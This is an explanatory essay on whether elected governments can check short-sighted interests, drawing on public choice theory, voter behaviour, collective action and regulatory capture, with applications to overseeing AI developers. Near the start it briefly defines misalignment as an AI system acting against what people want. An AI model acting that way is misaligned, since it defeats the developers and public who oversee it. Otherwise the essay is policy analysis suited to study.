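# Can democratic government check short-sighted interests, and what does the answer mean for overseeing powerful AI?

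## What would it mean for government to be a reliable check on short-sighted interests?

Governments often have to choose between benefits that arrive soon and benefits that arrive late, as they do with pensions, public debt, climate change and the oversight of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Many economists and political scientists doubt that elected governments choose well. Their doubt owes much to public choice theory, which economists such as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed in the 1960s. The theory assumes that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as people in markets do. If elections reward quick results, politicians will tend to deliver them, and government may then share the short-sightedness that people want it to correct in companies.

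In an invented example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has a new model ready to sell that would bring a profit of $2 billion this year. Its own staff estimate a 1 percent chance that the model will contribute, some years from now, to a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the profit. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $50 billion and a court took all of it after the disaster, their expected loss would be $500 million, so they would still expect to profit from releasing the model.

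Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Competition between developers makes this one harder to control. Suppose the managers would rather spend another year on tests, but a rival will sell a similar model in three months. If they wait, they give up much of the profit and postpone the danger by only three months. Managers at every company can reason this way, so they may all release their models sooner than any of them would like.

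Government is the usual remedy because it can bind all the competitors at once. People have turned to it on climate change for similar reasons. *Institutions, climate change* (2019) calls climate change "the quintessential long-term policy problem" because the damage will last for centuries, nobody knows exactly when or where it will fall, and polluters do not bear all the harm their emissions cause.

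A law requiring every developer to finish its tests before release would be a "policy investment", the political scientist Alan Jacobs's term for a policy that imposes losses now in return for larger benefits later. Ogami (2024) explains in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* that such a law requires deciding both how much society should give up now and who should give it up. Developers would lose sales, and customers would wait for a useful product. Both groups might oppose the law, as might a governor who wants a data centre built before the next election. They would be acting as short-horizon interests, meaning people or groups that gain if a decision favours the next few years, whatever the later consequences.

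The disaster in the example could result from misuse, when people use AI to do damage, or from misalignment, when an AI system acts against what people want. The difference matters for oversight because keeping criminals from using a model does little to stop the model from disobeying its own developer.

Oversight can also be top-down or bottom-up. In top-down oversight, one authority sets and enforces rules for all developers. A national agency, for example, might require companies to get a licence before releasing a powerful model. Bottom-up oversight comes from many separate actors, such as courts, insurers, evaluators, localities and citizens' groups. An insurer might charge more to a developer with poor safety tests. Bottom-up oversight still needs the state, since an insurer has little reason to care about those tests unless a court can make the developer pay damages.

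### When is favouring the present harmful?

If the new model would help doctors, delaying it also harms patients who are ill this year, so a government that speeds its release is not necessarily being short-sighted. In *Political Institutions for the Future*, the political theorist Simon Caney reserves the term "harmful short-termism" for two situations.

A choice can be short-sighted in two ways. In the first, people choose something that does them no harm in the near term, or even benefits them, but does them much greater harm later, leaving them worse off overall. Caney's example is a country committing to an energy system that will foreseeably cost more than an alternative. In the second, one generation violates its obligations to later generations. Judging this requires a view of what people owe their successors, which philosophers disagree about. Caney uses a rough standard of broadly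 equal opportunities for a good life over time. A standard that only required each generation to leave its successors enough would let the present generation favour itself much more.

In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy adds two reasons why favouring the present may be acceptable. Later generations may be richer and so better able to carry a burden, and money spent on a distant benefit might have earned more elsewhere.

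Caney's first test gives a less obvious answer for the developer than the $2 billion profit and $10 billion expected harm suggest. The profit is only part of the benefit. If customers gain another $15 billion beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $17 billion and release looks worthwhile. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent instead of 1, the expected harm is $30 billion and release looks reckless. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, so two far-sighted people could disagree about the decision. The arithmetic also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which the people facing the disaster may not accept. Still, if the harm would come within a few decades, most of the people at risk are already alive, so the case for caution does not depend on a theory of what we owe to people not yet born.

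Whether a government is short-sighted also depends on what it knew at the time. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney recalls the history of CFCs, which manufacturers adopted for refrigeration in place of more dangerous gases. Scientists discovered only in the 1970s that CFCs erode the ozone layer, so it seems unfair to call governments short-sighted for allowing them before then. Caney also warns that concern for the future does not make a policy fair or politically wise. Caney's example is the carbon tax that Emmanuel Macron's government introduced in France, which raised living costs for some of the poorest while the government cut taxes for the wealthy.

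### Whose short-sightedness?

Complaints about short-sighted democracy often conflate three claims: that voters are short-sighted, that politicians are short-sighted whatever voters want, and that organised groups override both. Each could be true without the others, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing about another.

If voters are the cause of short-sighted policy, elections produce it by working as intended, because a politician who represents the public faithfully will neglect the future. To test this, researchers have to study voters directly. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension programme. Respondents read about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a much more painful shortfall later. Some read that the shortfall would come in five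 years, others in 40. Support for the plan was nearly 20 percent higher among those given the five-year version.

Most of the resistance came from doubt that the plan would work or that later politicians would stick to it, rather than from impatience. Timing mattered only to respondents who had little trust in government. A promise that is hard to break, such as a trust fund with a legally fixed purpose, can address that doubt. If impatience were the main cause, there would be a stronger case for moving decisions further from voters. The experiment covered a single programme and measured opinions, which may not predict votes.

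Politicians could neglect the future even if voters were patient. A party that pays for an investment may lose office before the benefits arrive, and its successor may take the credit or spend the money on something else. This is a commitment problem, because current decision makers cannot bind future ones, or cannot convince others of a promise to do so.

Jacques, in *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, offers a way to tell whether parties avoid investments only because short-sighted voters would punish them, or also because they fear their successors will undo the work. If parties fear only voters, those sure to win or sure to lose can propose investments with little electoral risk, and those in close races should propose the fewest. If parties also fear their successors, one that is sure to lose has little reason to propose anything, and proposals should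 rise steadily with a party's chance of taking office.

Jacques found this steady rise for technology and infrastructure in the manifestos of parties in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Education followed neither pattern, getting the most space when the race was closest. That fits its appeal to students, parents and teachers, who benefit fairly soon. Manifestos contain promises, though, and parties may not keep them.

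Politicians may also misjudge the public. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada about an imaginary bridge in very poor repair. The politicians could patch it to last another ten years, or disrupt traffic for five years to build a replacement that would last at least 60. Sheffer and colleagues found no evidence that the nearness of the next election affected the choice, but politicians who thought that voters look ahead were more willing to build the new bridge. Of the politicians surveyed, 48 percent leaned towards seeing voters as focused on the short term, and 35 percent leaned towards seeing them as focused on the long term.

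If those beliefs drive decisions, representatives who misread a patient electorate can adopt short-sighted policies, and better information about voters would help more than longer terms of office. Politicians' own preferences could also shape those beliefs, since a politician who dislikes long projects may find it convenient to blame the voters.

The claim about organised groups is about the power of a few parties with large stakes over a public whose members each have little at stake. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) argues that such groups look further ahead than the average voter does, and that they will accept costs now to avoid larger ones later, though they would rather pass the costs to somebody else.

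Jacobs compared pension reform in two countries that both expected heavy costs as their populations aged. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest single peacetime tax increase, which would build up surpluses for later pensions. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain had far more freedom to act, with a large majority and highly centralised power, but its 1986 reform deferred most of the burden to future pensioners. Jacobs argues that groups accept an investment when political institutions stop them from shifting the burden to others, which was easier to do in Britain.

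Two countries are too few to prove this, but the argument matters for AI. A developer might plan decades ahead for itself and still press for rules that leave the public with the risk. Oversight by unelected officials would not solve that problem, because the developer could lobby them instead. Making the developer pay for the harm it causes would address the problem more directly.

### Right often enough, and better than the alternatives

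It seems reasonable to call government a reliable check if it is right often enough across many cases and does better than anything else that could do the job. It does not have to be infallible, since no institution catches every delayed harm.

To be a reliable check, a government must be right often enough both in what it blocks and in what it allows. A government that banned every new technology would never let a dangerous one through, but it would be no better a judge than one that approved everything. A single success or failure doesn't show whether a government is reliable. MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025), in *Democratic Institutions and Future Generations*, note that the bias towards the present is stronger in some democracies than in others. González-Ricoy points out that democracies differ greatly in how much debt they run up and how well they preserve their forests, and that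 features they all share, such as elections, cannot explain these differences. It is therefore more useful to ask how often governments get long-term decisions right, and under what conditions, than to ask whether democracy as such is short-sighted.

How often a government must get decisions right to count as reliable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A government that misjudges one road scheme in five can learn from the failure and do better on the next. With a technology that could cause irreversible harm, one bad decision could do permanent damage even if the government usually decides well.

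The economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) is a classic argument for comparing an institution with its alternatives. Demsetz was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies would invest too little in invention and concluded that government, or some other body not run for profit, should pay for it. Demsetz objected that studying companies alone cannot show whether government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and then awards the prize to the other.

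Condemning a real institution for falling short of an ideal one is the mistake Demsetz called the "nirvana approach." He preferred to compare real institutions with each other. The passage in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) shows that he still accepted an ideal as a standard, provided that the analyst measures every practical alternative against it.

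He named three errors that the nirvana approach encourages. The first is to assume that an alternative is better without examining it. The second is to forget that improvements take resources. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. By the same logic, some risk from AI would remain even under excellent oversight. The third is to expect people to be different from how they are. Caney's doubts about authoritarian government apply here, because its admirers find ordinary citizens short-sighted but imagine rulers who are not.

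The opening example of the developer shows that a market can fail, but not that a licensing agency would do better. The agency would have its own staff, budget and political masters, and real agencies have sometimes served the public badly. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* recounts Demsetz's examples of the American aviation regulator, which restricted entry by new airlines, and the communications regulator, which held back cable television.

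People who trust markets need to compare institutions just as much. A long list of regulatory failures does not show that insurers, courts or competition would have prevented the same harms. Demsetz himself failed to make the full comparison, according to Cole (2013) in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*. In a 1967 article, he argued for private property over common property by examining how costly it would be for a community to agree on rules for sharing, but he did not try to estimate the cost of dividing the property up.

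Cole also describes two legal scholars' dispute about courts, which bears on bottom-up oversight. Richard Epstein wanted judges to compensate many more landowners for losses caused by regulation. Neil Komesar replied that courts can hear only a small fraction of the claims this would produce, and that landowners might be better off with a flawed legislature. A plan to police AI through lawsuits would likewise need courts that could handle the number of claims.

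Demsetz's standard has its own weakness when the subject is new, because a strict comparison can favour existing institutions over untried ones that have no record. No international agency has ever controlled the training of AI models, and no insurer has paid for a disaster as large as the one in the opening example. Judgements about either have to rest partly on loose analogies with nuclear power, medicines or finance.

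Caney's test for reforms makes the comparison more manageable by asking how much a reform reduces harmful short-termism compared with doing nothing, and how it compares with other reforms a country could adopt instead. On the first question, removing part of the problem counts in a reform's favour. The second matters most when money, time or political support allow only one reform. If they allow both a licensing agency and a strict liability law, a legislature doesn't have to decide which is better before adopting either.

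## Why would elections reward short-sighted policy?

Economists and political scientists have described several ways elections could push governments towards short-sighted policy. Some depend on voters being ignorant or forgetful, while others would work even if every voter were rational and cared about the future. The differences matter because a reform that weakens one mechanism can strengthen another.

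### The cost of being informed

Anthony Downs, an American economist, gave the best-known explanation of why voters know so little about policy in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Downs treated political information as something people pay for with time and attention. In a simplified form, the value to a voter of becoming informed is

p × B − C

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter would gain if the better candidate won, and C is the cost of finding out which candidate is better.

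Suppose the better government would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result. The expected benefit of voting for the better party is then one cent. Comparing the parties' plans takes ten hours, which the voter values at $20 each, or $200 in total. The better government would have to be worth $200 million to the voter to justify that time. Economists call the decision not to study the plans rational ignorance. The same person might happily spend ten hours comparing cars, because a buyer gets the car they choose.

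Voters' ignorance favours the present because the immediate effects of policy are often easier to learn about than the later ones. People see a tax rise on their payslips, but they have to make an effort to learn whether a pension fund will run short in 2050, or whether a safety test would catch a dangerous AI model. John and MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that people save effort by relying on the recent past, which they can observe, instead of making forecasts. They suggest that decision makers may have done this with Covid-19, assuming that its risks resembled those of SARS and MERS rather than estimating them from the new virus's own infectiousness and death rate.

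Downs's calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that voters count only their own gains. If the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, a voter who cares about all of them should put B at $100 billion. Even with a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit is $10,000, which easily justifies ten hours of reading. The selfish version also implies that hardly anyone would vote, yet millions do. Voters can also learn with little effort from a party label, a newspaper or a well-informed friend, though this helps with long-term policy only if the source has looked into it.

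### Judging politicians by results

Voters who cannot study every policy could judge politicians by how things turn out. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which the voters (the principal) rely on a politician (the agent) whose interests differ from their own.

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models officeholders who profit from spending more than the public wants. For example, an overpaid contractor might return part of the money as campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Voters can threaten to vote out anyone who exceeds a certain limit, but if the limit is too strict, politicians will take as much as they can now and accept defeat. Voters therefore have to tolerate some private gain.

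How much gain voters have to let a politician take depends on how soon the next election comes. If politicians earn the same salary in office as they would outside it, Barro's formula puts the tolerated gain at a share 1 − e^(−rT) of the maximum, where r is the politician's discount rate (how fast later income loses value to them per year) and T is the length of a term in years. With a discount rate of 5 percent, voters must tolerate about 18 percent of the maximum under four-year terms and 26 percent under six-year terms. In this model, longer terms weaken voters' control because dismissal is more distant, although reformers often propose them to make politicians look further ahead. In a final term, voters can no longer threaten dismissal, though a party or a conditional pension may still reward good conduct.

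*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) assumes that voters see results but not the effort or luck behind them, which makes their task harder. Results depend on the politician's effort multiplied by luck, and the incumbent knows how lucky the times are before deciding how hard to work. Voters re-elect the incumbent if the results meet some standard. If the standard is too low, the incumbent can meet it with little effort, but if it is too high, the incumbent gives up whenever times are bad. In the paper's simplest case, where every level of luck is equally likely, the incumbent makes no effort half the time even under the best standard.

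Voters in this model ignore campaign promises because nothing forces the winner to keep them. Instead, they ask the question Ferejohn takes from a Kansas farmer: "But what have you done for me lately?" This retrospective voting gives politicians little reason to work on anything whose results will arrive after polling day.

A mayor might have to choose between spending money on roads, which voters notice at once, and on storm drains, which nobody notices until a severe storm. If such a storm has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of one during a four-year term is about 19 percent. A mayor who neglects the drains therefore has about a four in five chance of reaching the next election before a storm exposes the neglect.

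*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2023) shows that natural disasters can change election results even if voters are rational, because disasters give them new information about incumbents. In a 2008 comment at Econlib, David J. Balan guessed that prevention brings politicians high returns after a disaster, when the danger is fresh in voters' minds. He added that some potential threats are now catastrophic for the whole earth. Voters could not wait for one of those to happen before learning which politicians had prepared for it.

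Retrospective voting also works badly if people judge the incumbent only by what they themselves have received. In Ferejohn's model, the incumbent needs the support of a majority, so will satisfy whichever majority asks for least. Anyone left out would have done better by demanding less, so voters undercut one another until the incumbent can win without giving them anything. Voters regain control if they judge by some overall measure, such as the state of the national economy. Protection against disasters depends heavily on this kind of voting, because such protection benefits almost everyone a little and gives no group much reason to feel singled out for reward.

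### Booms timed for elections

The economist William Nordhaus applied retrospective voting to economic policy in a 1975 article, *The Political Business Cycle*. In his theory, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by spending more or making borrowing cheaper, but prices will rise faster later. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, and they remember recent conditions better than earlier ones.

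A government with an election in year 4 might stimulate the economy in year 3. Unemployment might fall from 6 percent to 4 percent by polling day, and inflation would climb from 2 percent to 5 percent in the year after. The government would then hold back spending to bring inflation down, counting on voters to forget the pain by the next election in year 8. Nordhaus (1989) writes that inflation also stays high over the long run when voters judge governments on past performance, because this gives the political system a short horizon. Consistent with such a cycle, the textbook authors Cowen and Tabarrok report that American disposable income grew by 3.01 percent in election years and 1.79 percent in others.

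Many economists objected that people would anticipate the pre-election stimulus. If workers expect inflation after every election, they will ask for higher wages in advance, and the stimulus will raise prices without creating many jobs. Voters who know what the government is doing will give it no credit for the boom. A decade after Nordhaus's article, Ferejohn noted research suggesting that these cycles may not occur if voters take account of economic constraints.

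That is a good objection to the crudest version of the theory, but it assumes that voters know why the government is spending. Drazen and Eslava (2012), in *Programmatic Targeting*, consider voters who don't know the government's motives. A government that repairs a district's schools before an election may be buying votes, or it may care about schools and keep spending on them afterwards. Because it may care, a rational voter who wants better schools has some reason to support it. Maskin and Tirole reach a similar result with voters who are unsure which groups an official favours. The official directs benefits to these voters to show concern for them, and long-term projects do this poorly because voters cannot yet see what they will receive.

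Nordhaus's theory explains when, within a term, a government imposes costs, but it explains less about long-term policy than people often suppose. A government that followed it would welcome a reform that hurt voters in year 1 and benefited them in year 4. It might also find the year after an election convenient for starting a much longer project, though it would have no reason to care about benefits in year 30. Ogami notes that writers who trace political short-termism to Nordhaus seem to assume that politicians avoid costly investments as an election approaches, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

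### How rational voters can punish prevention

Elections can produce too little prevention even when voters are patient and remember the past. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019), fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than would be good for voters. Yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. This happens because voters don't know politicians' motives.

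An invented example, simpler than Gailmard and Patty's model, shows how this can happen.

1. A town needs $100 million of flood defences, and everybody knows it. Nine politicians in ten are honest. The tenth would secretly take 10 percent of whatever the town spends. Voters cannot tell them apart.

2. A dishonest mayor who did not mind losing office would spend the most the budget allows, $150 million, and take $15 million. To win re-election, such a mayor would give up as much as $9 million of this. That means cutting spending to $60 million, which still yields $6 million, but no lower.

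3. If honest mayors spent the right amount, $100 million, dishonest ones would copy them. An honest mayor can prove the point only by spending less than $60 million, which a dishonest one would refuse to do.

4. Voters who see a mayor spend $59 million know that the defences are inadequate. They re-elect the mayor anyway, because they have found an honest one and the challenger might not be.

5. Voters who see a mayor spend $100 million conclude that the mayor is probably dishonest, since honest mayors spend less. They elect the challenger.

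Nine in ten mayors underspend and win. An honest mayor may hate this result but still underspend, because losing could hand the town to a dishonest successor. Voters have not made a mistake or undervalued the future, so teaching them about flood risk would change nothing. An audit that voters trusted would help, because honest mayors would no longer need to prove their honesty by underspending. Voters could similarly suspect that a minister who proposes an expensive agency to license AI models mainly wants a larger department.

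The argument depends on voters fearing that politicians will misuse the money. An experimental game described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* offers some support, since citizens contributed less to preventing a disaster when leaders could profit from exaggerating the cost. Gailmard and Patty point out that their model is consistent with major findings on voting and disasters, but those findings have other possible explanations. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) finds majority support for prevention in surveys of Americans, and suggests that voters may fail to reward it because they seldom hear about it. Gailmard and Patty's model proves that rational voters could cause underspending, but not that they usually do.

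More sophisticated voters can also make matters worse. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent who may know more than the public about a threat. Backward-looking voters judge the incumbent by what happened, so a competent incumbent uses this private knowledge to choose the policy. Forward-looking voters also consider what the choice of policy reveals about the incumbent's competence. In the model, a competent incumbent facing these voters ignores the private knowledge, even though it is the best available guide to the threat.

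### A benefit that the next government may cancel

Even a government that voters trusted completely might turn down a good investment because it cannot commit its successors to finishing it (the commitment problem).

Suppose a policy costs 100 now and yields 300 in year 8. If society discounts later benefits at 3 percent a year, the 300 is worth 300 / 1.03^8, or about 237, today. That is more than twice the cost, so the policy is worthwhile.

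The party in office faces two elections before the benefit arrives in year 8, and it counts the benefit only if it wins both. With a 50 percent chance at each election, it has a 25 percent chance of still being in office then. It values the benefit at 0.25 × 300 = 75, which is less than 100, so it rejects the policy. With an 80 percent chance at each election, it has a 64 percent chance of still being in office, values the benefit at 192, and accepts the policy. Discounting at 3 percent lowers these values to about 59 and 152 but changes neither decision. Without discounting, the party needs a chance of about 58 percent at each election for the policy to look worthwhile.

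A party may make this calculation out of selfishness, because it cares only about taking credit for the benefit and would get none if the benefit arrived under its rivals. But a public-spirited party would make the same calculation if it expected its rivals to cancel the policy on taking office, because then nobody would receive the 300. Such a party might decline to fund an AI safety institute that needs eight years to build up its expertise if the opposition had promised to close it.

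This result depends largely on the assumption that the party must win both elections. Suppose instead that the policy would survive a change of government, and that two parties have even chances at each election. The party that starts the policy then has a 50 percent chance of being in office in year 8, whether or not it loses the election in between, so it values the benefit at 150 and accepts. Making the policy harder to cancel changes the decision, even though voters are no more patient and elections are just as close.

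It is less clear how often the fear of cancellation decides real policies. Ogami finds the argument plausible but notes that the political theorist Michael MacKenzie, who made it in 2021, offered no substantive evidence for it. Ogami also cites a Swedish study in which local politicians saw less conflict between investing and winning votes when they thought a reversal was unlikely. This finding fits the argument, but the study measured what politicians perceived rather than what they did.

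If the argument is right, safer seats would encourage investment, as they do in the example when the party's chances rise from 50 to 80 percent, but they would also give voters less power over bad politicians. Ferejohn similarly found that voters control parties less well in a two-party system than when many parties compete, because a party that loses office can expect to return fairly soon and so fears defeat less. The prospect of returning gives a party more reason to care about year 8, but also more freedom to serve itself in the meantime.

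### Do voters' mistakes cancel out?

Downs's voters lack information, but their mistakes don't lean in any particular direction. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan made the stronger claim that voters' beliefs are systematically biased. His explanation also starts from the small chance that one vote will decide an election. People who hold a false belief about their own job or car soon suffer the consequences. But they have little reason to give up a false, comforting belief about trade policy, because holding it does them almost no harm when their vote will not change the policy.

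Caplan compared the American public's answers on economic questions with those of professional economists. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, more inclined to treat saving jobs as a goal in itself, and more pessimistic about the economy. Economists might be biased by their high incomes or by conservative politics, but large gaps remained after Caplan adjusted for these differences. That makes self-interest a poor explanation of the gaps, but it does not prove that the economists were right on every question.

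The standard reply is that voters' random errors cancel out in a large electorate. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that public opinion as a whole can therefore be stable and sensible even though most individuals know little. Imagine a million voters choosing between a good policy and a bad one. 900,000 know nothing and choose at random, while 100,000 understand the issue and vote for the good policy. The uninformed split almost evenly, so the good policy wins by about 100,000 votes.

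The result changes if the uninformed voters share a slight bias. If 56 percent of them prefer the bad policy, it gets 504,000 votes. The good policy gets the other 396,000 plus the 100,000 informed votes, and loses by 8,000. The reply to Caplan therefore depends on voters' mistakes being nearly independent, and a larger electorate does not help if they are not.

Donald Wittman defended voters on other grounds in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), arguing that ignorance need not lead to bias, since people can allow for a source they know is slanted, and that rival politicians have a strong incentive to expose each other's false claims. This seems more convincing for claims that voters can soon check. Rivals can disprove a false claim that unemployment has fallen within a week of hearing it, but a candidate who says that a dam will last 80 years will have retired before voters can know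 whether it does.

Caplan's list of four biases does not include a preference for the present, so the list alone does not show that voters neglect the future. Voters' errors about the future matter if they run in the same direction, and John and MacAskill describe two that might. People respond more strongly to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, and they are too confident of their ability to control risks. If most voters share these tendencies, their errors will add up and slow-moving dangers will get too little attention. But a vivid image can also lead people to overestimate a distant danger, so a shared bias could produce too much caution about some technologies and too little about others.

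### People who cannot vote

Long-term policies affect many people who have not been born. Ogami quotes Caney's description of them as "powerless", since they cannot vote, campaign or protest. John and MacAskill expect future generations to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one.

If voters care only about themselves, a good policy can fail because the people it would benefit can't vote yet. Suppose a measure would cost 10 million living people $100 each and bring $100 to each of 50 million people in the next century. It would cost $1 billion in total and bring $5 billion in benefits, before any discounting. But only the people who would pay could vote in a referendum, so the measure would fail even if they were perfectly informed and the government did exactly what they wanted.

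Real voters care about their children and grandchildren, and some care about strangers who will live much later. In *Future Publics*, MacKenzie (2013) argues that democracy can strengthen these concerns because it shapes people's preferences as well as counting them. He suggests that when citizens have to justify their positions to one another in public, they are more likely to consider the interests of people who are absent, and politicians who ignore the future may come to look irresponsible. This seems most likely to help the next generation or two, whom voters can picture, and less likely to help people who will live in 500 years.

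Future people cannot vote, but they also cannot sit on a company's board or overthrow a dictator, so their absence is a weaker objection to democracy than it may seem. An autocrat or a chief executive might choose to protect them, but so might a majority of voters.

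## How can a small organised group defeat a larger public?

A majority may want protection from some danger and still not get it, because the few who would pay for it fight harder than the many who would benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group usually won't band together to pursue a common interest, even if they all agree and know exactly what is at stake. Many political scientists had assumed that they would.

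### Five firms against 200 million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign would save an expected $20 million, so it would come out ahead even if the other four did nothing.

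The public could match that campaign with five cents from each person. But one person's five cents makes no noticeable difference, and if the rule passes, it protects people who gave nothing as much as those who paid. Similarly, a letter that raised the rule's chance of passing by one in a million would be worth only a thousandth of a cent to its writer. So each firm spends heavily and no citizen writes. Leaving others to pay for a shared benefit is called free riding, and it would happen even if every citizen had studied the rule.

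Firms are tempted to free ride too. If the campaign cost $30 million, no firm would pay for it alone, because each would save only $20 million. But five firms can meet, agree to pay $6 million each, and see who hasn't paid. This is why concentrated interests (a few parties with large stakes) often beat diffuse ones (many parties with small stakes).

Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members benefits that outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance or a professional journal. Altruism also helps, because a citizen who counts everyone's gains and losses values the rule at $1 billion, so a letter with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome is worth $1,000. Environmental charities depend on people who think this way, though most of the public never joins one.

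Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, takes from Olson the lesson that the weight of the groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. In Callander's account, a group's weight depends on its money, the number of votes it can deliver, how much the public sympathises with it, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. A rich industry can therefore lose if people dislike it.

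### When the industry wants the rule

Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that fighting over a government favour wastes resources. He compared it to theft, which moves money from one person to another but also leads burglars to spend time and money on their trade and householders to buy locks. Companies that lobby for or against a tariff likewise use up resources that could have produced something. Economists call this rent seeking, a name Anne Krueger gave it in 1974.

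In a model that Tullock published later, each competitor's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total spending. If n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Five firms competing for an exclusive licence worth $100 million would spend $16 million each, or $80 million in total, which is most of the licence's value. Actual lobbying budgets are usually tiny compared with the favours at stake, which is hard to reconcile with the model. Money may buy less influence than people imagine, or politicians may sell influence cheaply.

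In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Economists had mostly seen regulation as something governments impose on companies to protect the public. An industry may want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help fixing prices. In return, it can offer politicians votes and resources, including campaign money and jobs for party workers.

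His example of oil import quotas shows why companies might prefer rules to cash. The quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, while a payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. But new refineries could have claimed part of any cash subsidy, whereas the quotas protected existing refineries.

Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so were less threatened by lorries. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel lorries but only about a quarter for six-wheel ones. Results were weaker still in his study of when states began licensing occupations, where more than half of the estimated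 effects were statistically insignificant. Organised interests clearly mattered, but these results are weak evidence for a general rule.

If Stigler is right, a developer that asks for AI licensing may be hoping to keep out smaller rivals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument with Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In R Street's version, sincere safety campaigners provide the moral case for rules that large developers can afford and small ones can't. But a rule that helps a large company may also make the public safer, so the company's support is a reason to examine the rule rather than to reject it.

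### How officials balance industry against voters

Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976. In his model, an official who sets an industry's price wins support from companies as their profits rise and loses support from consumers as the price rises. At the price that gives companies the most profit, a small price cut barely reduces their profit but still pleases consumers. The official therefore sets the price below the one the industry would choose.

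The same reasoning applies to the safety rule if officials can choose how strict to make it. Let s be the strictness, from 0 for no rule to 1 for the full rule. The public gains $2 billion × s. The firms lose $1 billion × s², because the first precautions are the cheapest. An official who counts every dollar equally chooses the full rule. One who gives the firms' dollars five times as much weight maximises 2s − 5s² by choosing s = 0.2. The public then gains $400 million and the firms lose $40 million. If the only options were the full rule and no rule, this official would choose no rule.

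In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman conceded that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps more often than they seek it. He thought Stigler's theory worked better for what happens once a regulator exists and companies have to deal with it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his point that even useful safety rules can favour large firms. Large drug companies can afford the required trials more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed under the costs of the 2010 financial reforms.

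### How companies influence their regulators

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. It can work through money, jobs, knowledge or a shared outlook, and each of these needs a different remedy.

Money is the easiest form of influence to recognise. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. Most payments to politicians are legal, though, and a ban on gifts does not cover campaign donations.

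The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they oversee. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to anger companies there. But an agency that refused to hire anyone from the industry might have nobody who understood the technology. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, notes that the same people are often qualified for both kinds of job, and warns that they may come to think alike about the risks.

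Regulators also depend on companies for information. A company can tell the truth and still mislead an agency by choosing which tests to report. It can also offer its internal practices as a model for everyone, knowing that its rivals work differently. Giving the agency its own laboratory might solve this problem, but longer waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs would not.

Officials can come to share the industry's outlook without any bribe or promise. James Kwak, writing about the financial crisis, called this "cultural capture." Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations in the Obama White House, uses "epistemic capture" for officials who hear only part of the truth and believe it is the whole. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) also stress in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture need not involve corruption. A shared outlook is hard to legislate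 against, and the officials may not know they have one.

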